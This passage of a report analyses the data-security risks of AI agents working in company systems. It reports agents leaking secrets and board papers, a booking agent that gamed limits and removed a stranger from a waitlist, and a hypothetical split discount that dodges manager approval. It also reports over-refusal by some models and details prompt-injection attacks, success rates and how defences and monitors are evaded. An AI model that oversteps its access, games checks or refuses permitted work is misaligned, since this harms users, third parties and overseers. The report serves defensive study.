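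The evidence for this case is weaker than for the screenshots. The assistant's output included an admission of the leak, but a model can produce a plausible but false account of its own behaviour, so such an admission is worth checking against a record of the files the assistant opened. TechRadar also tagged the article with the name of NordLayer, a company that sells network security.

However, a small experiment suggests the behaviour is common. Kevin Roleke put realistic fake secrets into six software projects and asked several coding agents to help set the projects up. By Roleke's count, every agent leaked at least one secret in every project on every run. In one project, the agents leaked only one secret on average, although several were available. Roleke suggests this may be because the secrets were spread over several files. If so, where a developer stores a password affects how easily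 an agent exposes it, even when the agent's permissions stay the same.

Office agents also have access to more than they need. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) describes a report by Nudge Security, another vendor, on agents that people build inside customer databases and project trackers. These agents often run on an employee's credentials, as the renewal assistant does.

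Narrower access would have prevented some of these leaks but would not have solved the problem in Cyberhaven's task, because board materials can contain legitimate information for a product report. Permission to read a file covers both analyzing its contents and publishing them, yet, as Business Quarter points out, an agent may need confidential records for an internal analysis without needing to publish them.

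### Vague instructions

Roleke asked the agent to look around the code and help with setup. Reading configuration files is a sensible way to do that, and the request didn't mention passwords. Most people wouldn't think to say that passwords shouldn't be copied anywhere, because a human colleague would probably know that already.

The simulated user in Cyberhaven's experiment gave an even vaguer reply, handing the decision back to the agent. Busy people do this too. A sales representative who tells the renewal assistant to "include anything that might persuade them" presumably means this customer's own usage figures and support history. But taken literally, the instruction also covers another customer's savings, or an internal email about how low the price could go.

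Clearer instructions help with the dangers that the user foresees. But people often delegate a task because they haven't read the files, so they can't list everything the agent should leave out. Instructions to retrieve information more thoroughly increased privacy violations in CI-Work, according to the summary of the LeadDev article. This is plausible, because an agent that gathers more material has more chances to use something it shouldn't.

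### Misjudging who may see what

Even an agent with suitable access and clear instructions has to decide which facts belong in a particular message. In the renewal, the proposal should include the customer's own discount but not a colleague's opinion of the customer's finance director, though both may come from the same email thread. This is the problem of contextual integrity. Fu and colleagues built CI-Work to test agents on it, using material like that found in emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts.

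An agent can't tell from a "confidential" label what to do here, because some confidential information has to go to some people. Cyberhaven's agents failed at an easier version of the problem, in which the audience was the general public, which has no right to see board papers. The agents had often recognised that the material was confidential, so in those runs at least, better labels would probably not have helped much.

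LeadDev concludes from CI-Work that more capable models leak more. This is plausible because a capable agent finds more information and fits more of it into its answer. But part of the pattern may come from how researchers measure leaks. In its report on the Singaporean and Korean tests, the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) warns that an agent may look safe only because it failed at its task before it could leak anything. An agent that refuses legitimate requests may also leak little without being good at deciding what to share.

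AgentCIBench, a test from the German research group UKP Lab, deals with this by listing both what an agent must share in each scenario and what it must not. Of the models tested, only Claude Opus 4.7 was both capable and careful. GPT-5.4 also leaked comparatively little, but mainly because it refused 41.9% of the tasks. Most of the models were bad at separating useful from inappropriate information, and one model's success doesn't show that the problem is solved. But that success does count against LeadDev's stronger claim that language models can't separate the two.

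Agents can also leak information through their web searches. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung and Pardinas (2026) studied research agents that combine a company's private documents with web searches. Suppose the renewal assistant searches for news of the customer's merger, then for the usual discount on a three-year contract in the customer's industry, then for a particular competitor's product. Each search looks harmless, but whoever runs the search service could combine them and work out much of the negotiation, even though the assistant sent no documents or messages.

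In tests by Gurung and Pardinas, agents frequently leaked private information in this way. Training a model only to perform the research task made the leaks worse. A detailed search query tends to get a better answer, and nothing in that training discouraged the model from including private details. Gurung and Pardinas therefore propose a training method that considers both leaks and correct answers.

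### Reaching the goal by unintended means

An agent can also understand the request and complete it in a way the user would have forbidden. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) described such a case in a notice on 11 August. An AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change.

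The agency based its notice on an ABC News report from the day before, and the notice adds no separate investigation of what happened. ASD connects the case to specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its objective through a shortcut or loophole that conflicts with what the user intended.

No confidential data leaked in this case. It was an integrity failure, and it harmed a stranger who had never agreed to use an AI agent. The booking system was also at fault, because it should have rejected reservations outside the permitted period and changes to someone else's place. ASD lists poorly enforced boundaries and ambiguous instructions among the other factors that make such actions more likely. It advises operators of online services to check their software for weaknesses that agents might exploit.

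Agents can also take harmful shortcuts when they meet an obstacle. Udinmwen describes an AI coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected all the variables stored on the computer and exposed live passwords. Most conventional programs would have reported the missing file and stopped. People value agents because they work around small problems like this, so a company can't remove the behaviour entirely without losing much of the benefit.

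The renewal assistant could do something similar if it had permission to edit customer records. Suppose the company requires a manager's approval for any discount above 20%, and the customer has been promised 22%. The assistant might enter two discounts of 11%, and the system would accept both. The proposal would be ready on time with roughly the price the customer expected, but the manager would not have seen the discount.

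### Why defences against prompt injection don't help

Defences against prompt injection try to stop an outsider's text from directing the agent. In Cyberhaven's experiment, the user gave the instructions and the confidential facts came from the company's own files, so a filter for planted commands would have found none. A model that treated the board papers purely as information would have passed a test for prompt injection, but it could still have published them.

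For the same reason, a low attack success rate is weak evidence that an agent won't leak data by accident. Anthropic's coding agent did well in the injection test Anthropic commissioned, but that test did not measure whether the agent would put a password in the wrong place during ordinary work.

A check that compares each action with the user's request would catch some accidents. It might have stopped the gym assistant from removing another customer, since the user had asked only for a class. It would be less useful against Cyberhaven's leaks, because the user had asked the agent to publish a report and the agent did so. To find the mistake, the check would have to identify which facts in the report should not be public, which is the judgement the agent got wrong.

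An accidental leak requires only two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, access to private data and a way to send it out. Even if a company kept all strangers' emails and outside web pages away from the renewal assistant, it could still send one customer's price to another.

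## Which threats matter most, judging by tests and incidents?

The renewal assistant could leak a customer's price because a stranger's email redirected it, a thief stole its mail token, or it misjudged who should see the price. Few companies can work on all of these problems at once, so they need to know roughly which are likely and which would do the most damage. Researchers have measured prompt injection in detail but have far fewer figures for stolen credentials or accidents. Incident reports cover more of the threats, but they usually don't include how often nothing went wrong.

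### PromptArmor's test of office agents

*FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, is one of the newest tests. The security company PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic professional work, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had discovered. For example, an agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy while reading material that contains an attacker's instructions. The attackers' goals included stealing data, running ransomware and changing systems without permission. The attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that reach their goal, varied greatly among the 22 models.

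| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95% confidence), in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 51.4% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

At the top of the table, Gemini 4 Carbon's true attack success rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 4.6%. That range overlaps with Argon's, so the test can't establish which of the two is safer, but it does distinguish Carbon from Claude Fable 5.2. All the published percentages are consistent with 210 runs per model, which would make Carbon's 2.4% just five successful attacks. PromptArmor's notes also list "k=5", which probably means it ran each test case five times. Running one case five times gives less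 information than running five different cases, so the real uncertainty may be somewhat larger than the margins of error suggest.

PromptArmor sells AI security services and advertises that its attacks succeed against leading models more often than those in other benchmarks, so it had a reason to choose attacks that work. That should make its absolute success rates higher than an average attacker would achieve, but it affects comparisons between models less. The gap between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7, two models from the same developer, is far too large for the choice of attacks alone to explain. A company that picks an agent's model mainly on price could easily end up with one that is vulnerable to ten times as many attacks as the best model.

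### Results in the developers' system cards

Developers publish their own safety results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the Fable model in PromptArmor's test, has some of the most detailed figures on injection. One set comes from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of NIST) and several model developers also worked on the benchmark.

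Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from its contests because they worked on several models, and ran them in 37 scenarios. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Gray Swan ran these tests, but Anthropic chose which results to publish. It left out models that contestants had recently targeted, because attacks tailored to those models would have put them at a disadvantage.

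Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card.

OpenAI tests direct and indirect injection separately. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks, which OpenAI generated with another model. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against two other versions of GPT-5.6. For the next generation, the figures in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) work out at 0.01% for direct attacks and 2.87% for indirect ones. Only the indirect figure is very relevant to the renewal assistant.

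Other developers have published less. When VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents in 2026, it found no injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models, so the evidence on those models came from outside Google. Meta was using AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks from 2024. A good score on AgentDojo now reveals little, because older attack methods probably no longer work on leading models, as PromptArmor argues.

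### One model, five scores

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's test and 33.3% in PromptArmor's. The results for Claude Opus 5 vary even more.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | How the attacks were made | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Fixed attacks from contests | 0.4% on one attempt, 4.8% within 15 | Anthropic |
| Browser tasks | Professional testers' attacks, developed against an older model | 2.09%, or 0% with extra safeguards | Anthropic |
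| Coding tasks, first attacker | An automated attacker that had practised on the same scenarios | 2.68% of attempts, but 27 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts each | Anthropic |
| Office tasks | PromptArmor's attacks, added to GDPval tasks | 10.0% | PromptArmor |
| Coding tasks, stronger attacker | The same tool after longer and more varied training | 90.93% of attempts, and all 40 scenarios | Anthropic |

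Much of this spread comes from differences between the attackers. Gray Swan's benchmark replays existing attacks, while the coding tests used an automated attacker that had first practised on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models. After Gray Swan trained this attacker for longer, its success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90% on the same scenarios.

Anthropic regards this as a stress test and doesn't expect such rates in practice. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent, and they risk detection with each attempt. These are fair reasons not to use 91% as a forecast, but they apply less to widely sold products, because an attacker can subscribe to the same assistant as the victim and practise on it.

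Benchmark results also go out of date as new attacks appear. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in an earlier round of Gray Swan's test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time. By September the figure was 4.8%. Anthropic had by then added nine scenarios and 670 newer attacks and changed some test conditions, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the model became less secure.

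Results also depend on which safeguards the testers switch on. Extra safeguards cut the attack success rate to zero in the browser test of Opus 5, and to 18.21% for the stronger attacker in the coding test, although that attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Some results come partly from a different model than the one named in the table. When one of Anthropic's filters suspects that a request involves hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the first coding test of Fable 5.1, the older model gave 95% of the answers, and no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests may have been easier, since the filter had let them through. Customers get the same substitution, however, so the combined result is closer to what they would experience.

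Testers also differ in what they count as a successful attack. In one of Gray Swan's contests, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and also hid it from the user. An attack that stole data would have counted as a failure if the agent mentioned the theft in its answer.

FrontierBreach is probably the closest match for the renewal assistant, because it uses office tasks and measures whether an attacker reached a harmful goal. On that basis, it is reasonable to assume that between 2% and 10% of well-made attacks would succeed against the best current models, and a third or more against many cheaper ones.

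### From one attempt to many

A success rate of 2.4% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. Suppose every attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the others. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and all of n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 2.4%, an attacker with 30 attempts would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. At Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 10%, the chance would be about 96%. Even at 0.1%, Fable 5.1's rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker would have an even chance after about 700 attempts. Sending 700 emails costs almost nothing.

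But real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives measured success rates for an older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The formula predicts 38% after ten attempts, which is close, but 99% after 100. The coding tests show the same pattern. If every attempt on Fable 5.1 had a 9.26% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios, yet nine were never broken.

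An average success rate can hide differences between situations. If one company in ten has an agent that always obeys a certain planted instruction, and the other nine have agents that never do, the average success rate is 10%. Sending the instruction 30 times to one randomly chosen company still gives only a 10% chance of success, because repeating it doesn't change the result. If each agent instead obeyed at random one time in ten, the chance of at least one success would be 96%.

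*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research suggesting that a large set of successful attacks may consist mostly of one attack, repeated. Training agents on more of these attacks even made the agents easier to hijack. A company could therefore try a thousand variants of one trick on its assistant and still not have tested it thoroughly.

But dependence can also help the attacker, who learns from each failure. In the contest where agents had to hide the harm, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, including some against every model. Gray Swan found that successes kept coming at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. An attacker can also reuse a working attack on many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand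 inboxes, which could take over every vulnerable agent that summarises it. Losses could therefore arrive in clusters, with long quiet periods in between.

None of these percentages is a rate per email. Nearly all the email a company receives contains no attack, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much does. The tests also skip several steps that a real attacker has to get through. Anthropic, for example, selects its browser scenarios so that the model always encounters the attack. In practice, an email to the sales representative has to pass the spam filter, and the renewal assistant then has to retrieve it while working on a relevant task. If only one attack in ten got that far, a 2.4% success rate would become 0.24% per malicious email sent, and 30 such emails would give about a 7% chance of at least one success instead of 52%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but a company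 could measure its own by sending its assistant harmless test messages.

### What has happened outside the tests

Most published attacks on agents are demonstrations, in which researchers attack their own accounts and report the flaw. The Copilot disclosures are of this kind, since nobody has identified a victim of any of them. Constantin counts four research teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. VentureBeat reports that PromptArmor attacked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, only days after its release, and showed that a planted file could make it hand over confidential files without the user authorising anything. Such demonstrations prove that a flaw exists and that a skilled person can exploit it, but they can't show how many criminals are trying to.

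Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against agents. Such tools are a sign of intent and let less skilled people carry out attacks that someone else devised, but their existence doesn't establish that anybody has lost data.

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a stranger case from December, in which a developer's agent was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal work, some of the developer's requests began to return errors containing instructions for the agent to provide information the requests didn't need: the user's login name and email address, the computer's public internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and permitted tools.

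Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the prompts. It called them a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, said it would use the details only for security, and promised to stop sending such countermeasures as prompts. It said a high rate of requests had triggered them, but that doesn't explain why the developer could also trigger the response with a single request. The developer supplied nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

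Whatever its purpose, this was a real attempt to get information out of customers' agents. It also shows a problem for companies that decide whether to trust content based on who sent it. The instructions came over an authenticated connection from a supplier the customer had chosen, so a rule that trusted known business partners would have let them through.

The clearest confirmed losses have involved ordinary theft, as with the Drift tokens and the breaches at model providers, or accidents, such as coding agents putting screenshots in public repositories.

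Criminals may have had little need for prompt injection so far. A stolen token works until someone revokes it and can export a whole database, whereas a planted instruction may fail and usually reaches only what one agent is reading. Injection will become more useful to them as more companies give agents access to their mail. Some successful injections may also have gone unnoticed.

Surveys suggest that sensitive data exposure through AI tools is common. In BlackFog research reported in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure* (Coker, 2026), 47% of security leaders said their organisation had experienced it. Of these incidents, 77% involved a tool the company had approved, so banning unapproved tools would not have prevented most of them.

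That 47% covers exposures through AI tools in general, not just attacks on agents, and could include an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot. BlackFog also sells software that prevents data theft, so it would benefit from a high figure. But only 48% of respondents could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools, and 56% said agents acting for employees fell outside their existing controls. Many of these organisations would have trouble noticing a leak by an agent, so the survey could as easily understate the problem as exaggerate it.

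### Ranking the threats

The ranking below is a judgement about a company that connects an agent like the renewal assistant to its mail, contracts and customer records, using one of the more resistant current models. The threats overlap because an attacker can use prompt injection to take control of an agent, then use that control for exfiltration or tool misuse. To separate them, "exfiltration" in the table covers only theft through an agent that an attacker has redirected, and "tool misuse" covers only deliberate harm. A rank of 1 means most likely or most severe.

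| Threat | Likelihood | Severity | How firm the placing is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental disclosure | 1 | 4 | Likelihood firm; severity uncertain |
| Credential theft | 2 | 1 | Severity firm; likelihood fairly firm |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 5 on its own | Likelihood weak, and may rise quickly |
| Exfiltration through the agent | 4 | 2 | Below injection for certain; severity fairly firm |
| Tool misuse | 5 | 3 | Weak on both |

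Accidental disclosure is the most likely threat because it needs no attacker and can happen during any ordinary task. It has happened at real companies, and in Cyberhaven's experiment agents published confidential material in most runs. Its severity is harder to judge. Putting one customer's price in another customer's proposal is embarrassing and may breach a contract, but it usually does no further damage. Publishing board papers on a public website is much worse, and the known cases lack reliable cost estimates.

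Credential theft ranks second in likelihood and first in severity. As the Drift case showed, one theft can expose many companies' records, along with passwords to their other systems. The likelihood is less certain because the confirmed victims come from a few large incidents, which are a poor basis for estimating one company's risk in a given year.

Prompt injection has the best test data of these threats, and it shows clearly that attackers can redirect every leading model some of the time. The field data is the worst, and nobody knows how often attackers try it on an ordinary sales department. It ranks third largely because there are few confirmed cases, and it could overtake credential theft if the tools that criminals are developing work well. It ranks last for severity only because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions does no harm until it discloses or changes something.

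Whatever the true rates are, exfiltration through the agent must be less likely than injection, because the attacker needs a successful injection, valuable data and an outbound channel. Exfiltration is more severe than most accidents because the attacker chooses what to take.

Tool misuse ranks last for likelihood mainly because few deliberate cases have been reported. It would rank higher if the table included accidents, such as the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. Its severity depends almost entirely on what the agent's tools can do. The renewal assistant can send a false price or false bank details, which a customer might catch with a phone call.

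Based on both likelihood and severity, credential theft deserves the most attention, followed by accidental disclosure, with exfiltration through the agent a close third. Exfiltration would move ahead of accidental disclosure if strangers could email the agent and it used one of the weaker models in PromptArmor's test, where a third or more of attacks succeed. Tool misuse belongs near the top if an agent can approve payments on its own, because the company may not get the money back.

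## How far do model safeguards and human approval help?

The easiest safeguards to add to an agent all rely on judgement. A company can choose a model whose developer trained it to resist planted instructions, add a second model that checks what the agent reads or does, or have a person approve risky actions. Any of these would make the renewal assistant safer, but the model or person can judge wrongly, and an attacker can keep trying until that happens.

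### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that gives every instruction full control of the computer, whoever wrote it. Real operating systems have levels of privilege. The paper proposes similar levels for models, which would be trained to follow the more privileged source when instructions conflict.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains models to rank instructions by their source. From highest to lowest, the ranks are OpenAI's own instructions, the developer's, the user's, and text that tools return. In principle, the model starts with every possible response and works down the ranks. Each instruction narrows the set of acceptable responses, and the model ignores any instruction that would leave none.

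Suppose the sales representative tells the assistant to send the proposal only to the customer. A stranger's emailed request for a copy conflicts with that, so the model should ignore it. If the representative says only "send the customer the proposal", an extra copy breaks no instruction, so the rule, read literally, allows it. The developer could tell the model to take no instructions from email at all, but the model would then also ignore the customer's genuine request for a particular format.

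OpenAI's training tasks are simple, such as keeping a PIN secret, so that a short program can check the answer. An attacking model writes a lower-ranked message to try to make the model being trained break the rule, then revises the message based on the result. The training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked instruction. After this training, a small OpenAI model resisted 100% of the attacks in an internal injection test, up from 44%.

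That test used fixed attacks. When OpenAI paid 127 people to attack the model and let them refine their attempts, the attackers succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% before the training. Adding a second model to check the answers reduced this to 7.1%. The tasks were the simple ones used in training, so these rates are weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed in office work.

The training slightly lowered the model's scores on two measures of how well people would like its answers. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalise needless refusals, the model refused many more harmless requests.

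Models also find it harder to decide which instruction takes priority when there are more levels of authority. In a company, a manager outranks a representative on discounts, and a customer may decide the format of a proposal but not its price. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested thirteen models on conflicts among many levels of authority, and the best got only 42.7% right.

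### SecAlign

*SecAlign* (2024) describes a way to fine-tune a model, which means training it further, on examples of injection. Each example combines an instruction from the owner with some data, and the data contains a second, planted instruction. For instance, the owner asks for a summary of an email that also contains an unrelated question. The training compares two answers: A, which summarises the email, and B, which answers the planted question. It minimises

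−log σ(β × [log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − log(p(B) / p₀(B))])

where p is the probability the model now gives an answer and p₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. The result falls as A becomes more likely relative to B. Nobody has to label the answers by hand, because the owner's instruction is always the right one to follow.

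When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a large open model in *Meta-SecAlign*, the share of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that the model completed with no attacks present fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. In training, the planted instruction had always come at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent is often the user's own request.

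Chen and colleagues fixed this by putting about half of the planted instructions at the beginning and by using the model's own earlier answers as training examples. The fixed model completed 84.5% of the tasks, more than the original did, but other models lost one or two percentage points. The defence cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 14.7% to 1.9%, and it adds no delay because it is applied entirely during training.

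The training still doesn't guarantee protection. On a different test, an attacker with full access to the model's internals succeeded 47.1% of the time after the training, compared with 98.1% before it. Attackers have that access only to open models, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of adaptive attack also work.

### Filters on what the agent reads

An input filter is usually a small model that scans the text each tool returns and drops anything that looks like an attack. It takes little compute and works with any agent, but a false alarm can stop legitimate work. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen filters on harmless tool results from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. One filter, PIGuard, classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with complete confidence.

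Filters flagged anywhere from none to over 90% of harmless tool results. Even a modest rate adds up over a task. A filter that flags 1% of harmless results would interrupt about 14% of attack-free renewals that need fifteen tool results. A ProtectAI filter flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless results and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

| Filter | Harmless tasks stopped: AgentDojo | Harmless tasks stopped: τ-bench | Attacks caught: AgentDojo | Attacks caught: τ-bench | Attacks caught: BIPIA |
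|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Meta) | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 1.6% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The figures for stopped tasks use each filter's default setting. For the attacks caught, Liu adjusted each filter to flag 1% of harmless texts.

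PIGuard's developers trained it on more than a thousand examples from BIPIA, an older set of injection tests, so its excellent score on that set may not carry over to other attacks. The Horizon-Labs filter was not trained on either of the two agent tests but did best on them, probably because its training examples looked like tool results. A company choosing a filter should therefore test it on its own agent's tool results before relying on a published score.

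The attacks in Liu's test did not adapt to the filter, so an attacker who knew the filter would do better. Filters are also weak against messages that contain no obvious command. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) used pairs of business emails that differed in one clause, such as a false claim that someone had authorised an action. Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble this kind of deception.

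### Checks on what the agent does

An output filter examines the agent's answer or its next action. It can catch accidents as well as attacks because it doesn't need to identify what caused a dangerous action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check for the company's coding agent. Before the agent takes a potentially harmful action, a second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests, and decides whether the user authorised the action.

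Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the checker's input, so that the agent can't persuade the checker to make a bad decision. It also removes the text that tools returned, so that planted instructions can't reach the checker. As a result, the checker can't determine where a detail came from. In the renewal, it could detect that the assistant was about to email a particular address, but not whether the address came from the customer database or a stranger's message.

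A fast version of the check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic added a slower second check of the actions that the first one flagged, which cut that rate to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. The combined check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

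A false alarm here is less disruptive than with a filter that stops the task, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to ask the user.

### AgentSentry

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a more direct test of whether outside text has diverted an agent. The test removes the suspicious text and checks whether the agent still tries to do the same thing.

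Suppose the assistant has read an email and is about to copy the proposal to an extra address. AgentSentry pauses it and reruns the decision without carrying anything out. In one rerun, it replaces the representative's request with a standard question about whether the email is trying to direct the agent, and which passages do so. It then cuts those passages and tries again with the original request. The main score is

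S = p(original) − p(cut)

where p is the share of reruns in which the agent proposes the same action, with the email either complete or cut. The published tests used one rerun of each kind, so S is 1 if the action disappears and 0 if it survives. AgentSentry raises an alarm if S is positive and the reruns with the standard question also point to the removed passages. It also looks for a trend over three consecutive tool results, because an attack may divert an agent gradually.

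After an alarm, the agent continues with the cut version of the email. In one set of attacked tasks, agents completed 92% of the tasks when they continued, compared with 55% when they stopped at the alarm. No attack succeeded in either case.

With AgentSentry, none of the 949 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against any of the three models tested, which puts the true success rate for attacks like these below about 0.4%. Agents completed 76.1% of the attacked tasks on average. AgentSentry wrongly intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks, while the ProtectAI filter intervened in 61% to 65% in the same tests, close to Liu's figure. AgentSentry's main drawback is delay, as an average harmless task took 38 seconds instead of 17. It also used two and a half times as much text.

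Zhang and colleagues also tried to break AgentSentry. In longer tasks, where planted text took effect many steps later, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. They also designed attacks specifically to get past AgentSentry. Of the 19 that worked without the defence, two succeeded against it, both by presenting a false recipient as an ordinary fact. AgentSentry looks for text that contains instructions and doesn't check whether facts are true, so an email with a false claim about a promised discount would probably pass too. The AgentDojo tests also used old models, including GPT-3.5, and Zhang and colleagues were testing a defence they had built themselves.

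### Why a defence has to face attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks measures how well it handles attacks its developers could already have seen. Real attackers can practise on the same product and change whatever fails, so security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that most of the twelve published defences they tested failed against attackers who adapted. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study that tested eight defences against indirect injection and found that adaptive attacks got past all of them.

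A defence that fails such a test can still be useful, since few criminals will put that much effort into attacking one sales department. But the failure shows that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test doesn't justify promising near-zero risk. A company can ask a vendor whether the testers knew about the defence, how many attempts they had, and whether they could change their attacks after each failure.

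Developers can use adaptive attackers for training too. OpenAI built one by training an attacking model against a group of defending models, so that each side had to improve. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against an older model, GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 to resist the attacker and reports no loss of normal ability. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, GPT-5.6 failed a sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier. But a third of PromptArmor's attacks worked on GPT-5.6, so resistance to one strong attacker doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

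### Approval by a person

An approval step pauses the agent before a risky action and asks a person to allow or refuse it. Like a check on actions, it can stop both attacks and accidents, but only if the person pays attention. The person may also know things that no model was told.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To test this, Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and adding the testers' refusals would have stopped only six more.

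The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real employee. Anthropic was also arguing for its own checker. These caveats less easily explain why refusals fell during a session. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. People also respond to this approval fatigue by turning the requests off. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had either bypassed the permission system or turned off future requests for a type of command.

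*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, found in preliminary research with 12 participants that people were often unaware when their attention lapsed. Flawed work is hard to spot partly because it tends to look complete and plausible.

Even an attentive person may approve the wrong action, because the request may contain the agent's own summary of it. An agent diverted by an attacker could still write "send the renewal proposal to the customer". *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) cites research on coding agents in which the summary a person approved differed from what the software then did. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automatic checker for this reason, but a human approver may have little other information. A better request would come from the mail software and show the actual recipient, text and attachments.

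Conventional software should also decide when to ask the user for approval, because an agent that doesn't recognise a risk won't ask about it. In most of the runs where Cyberhaven's agents leaked data, the agent had published the report before the simulated user's first reply.

Approval also slows agents down, and speed is much of the reason for using them. An overnight task may wait until morning for one click. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automatic checker complete about 25% more code changes, though keen users may have been both more productive to begin with and quicker to adopt it.

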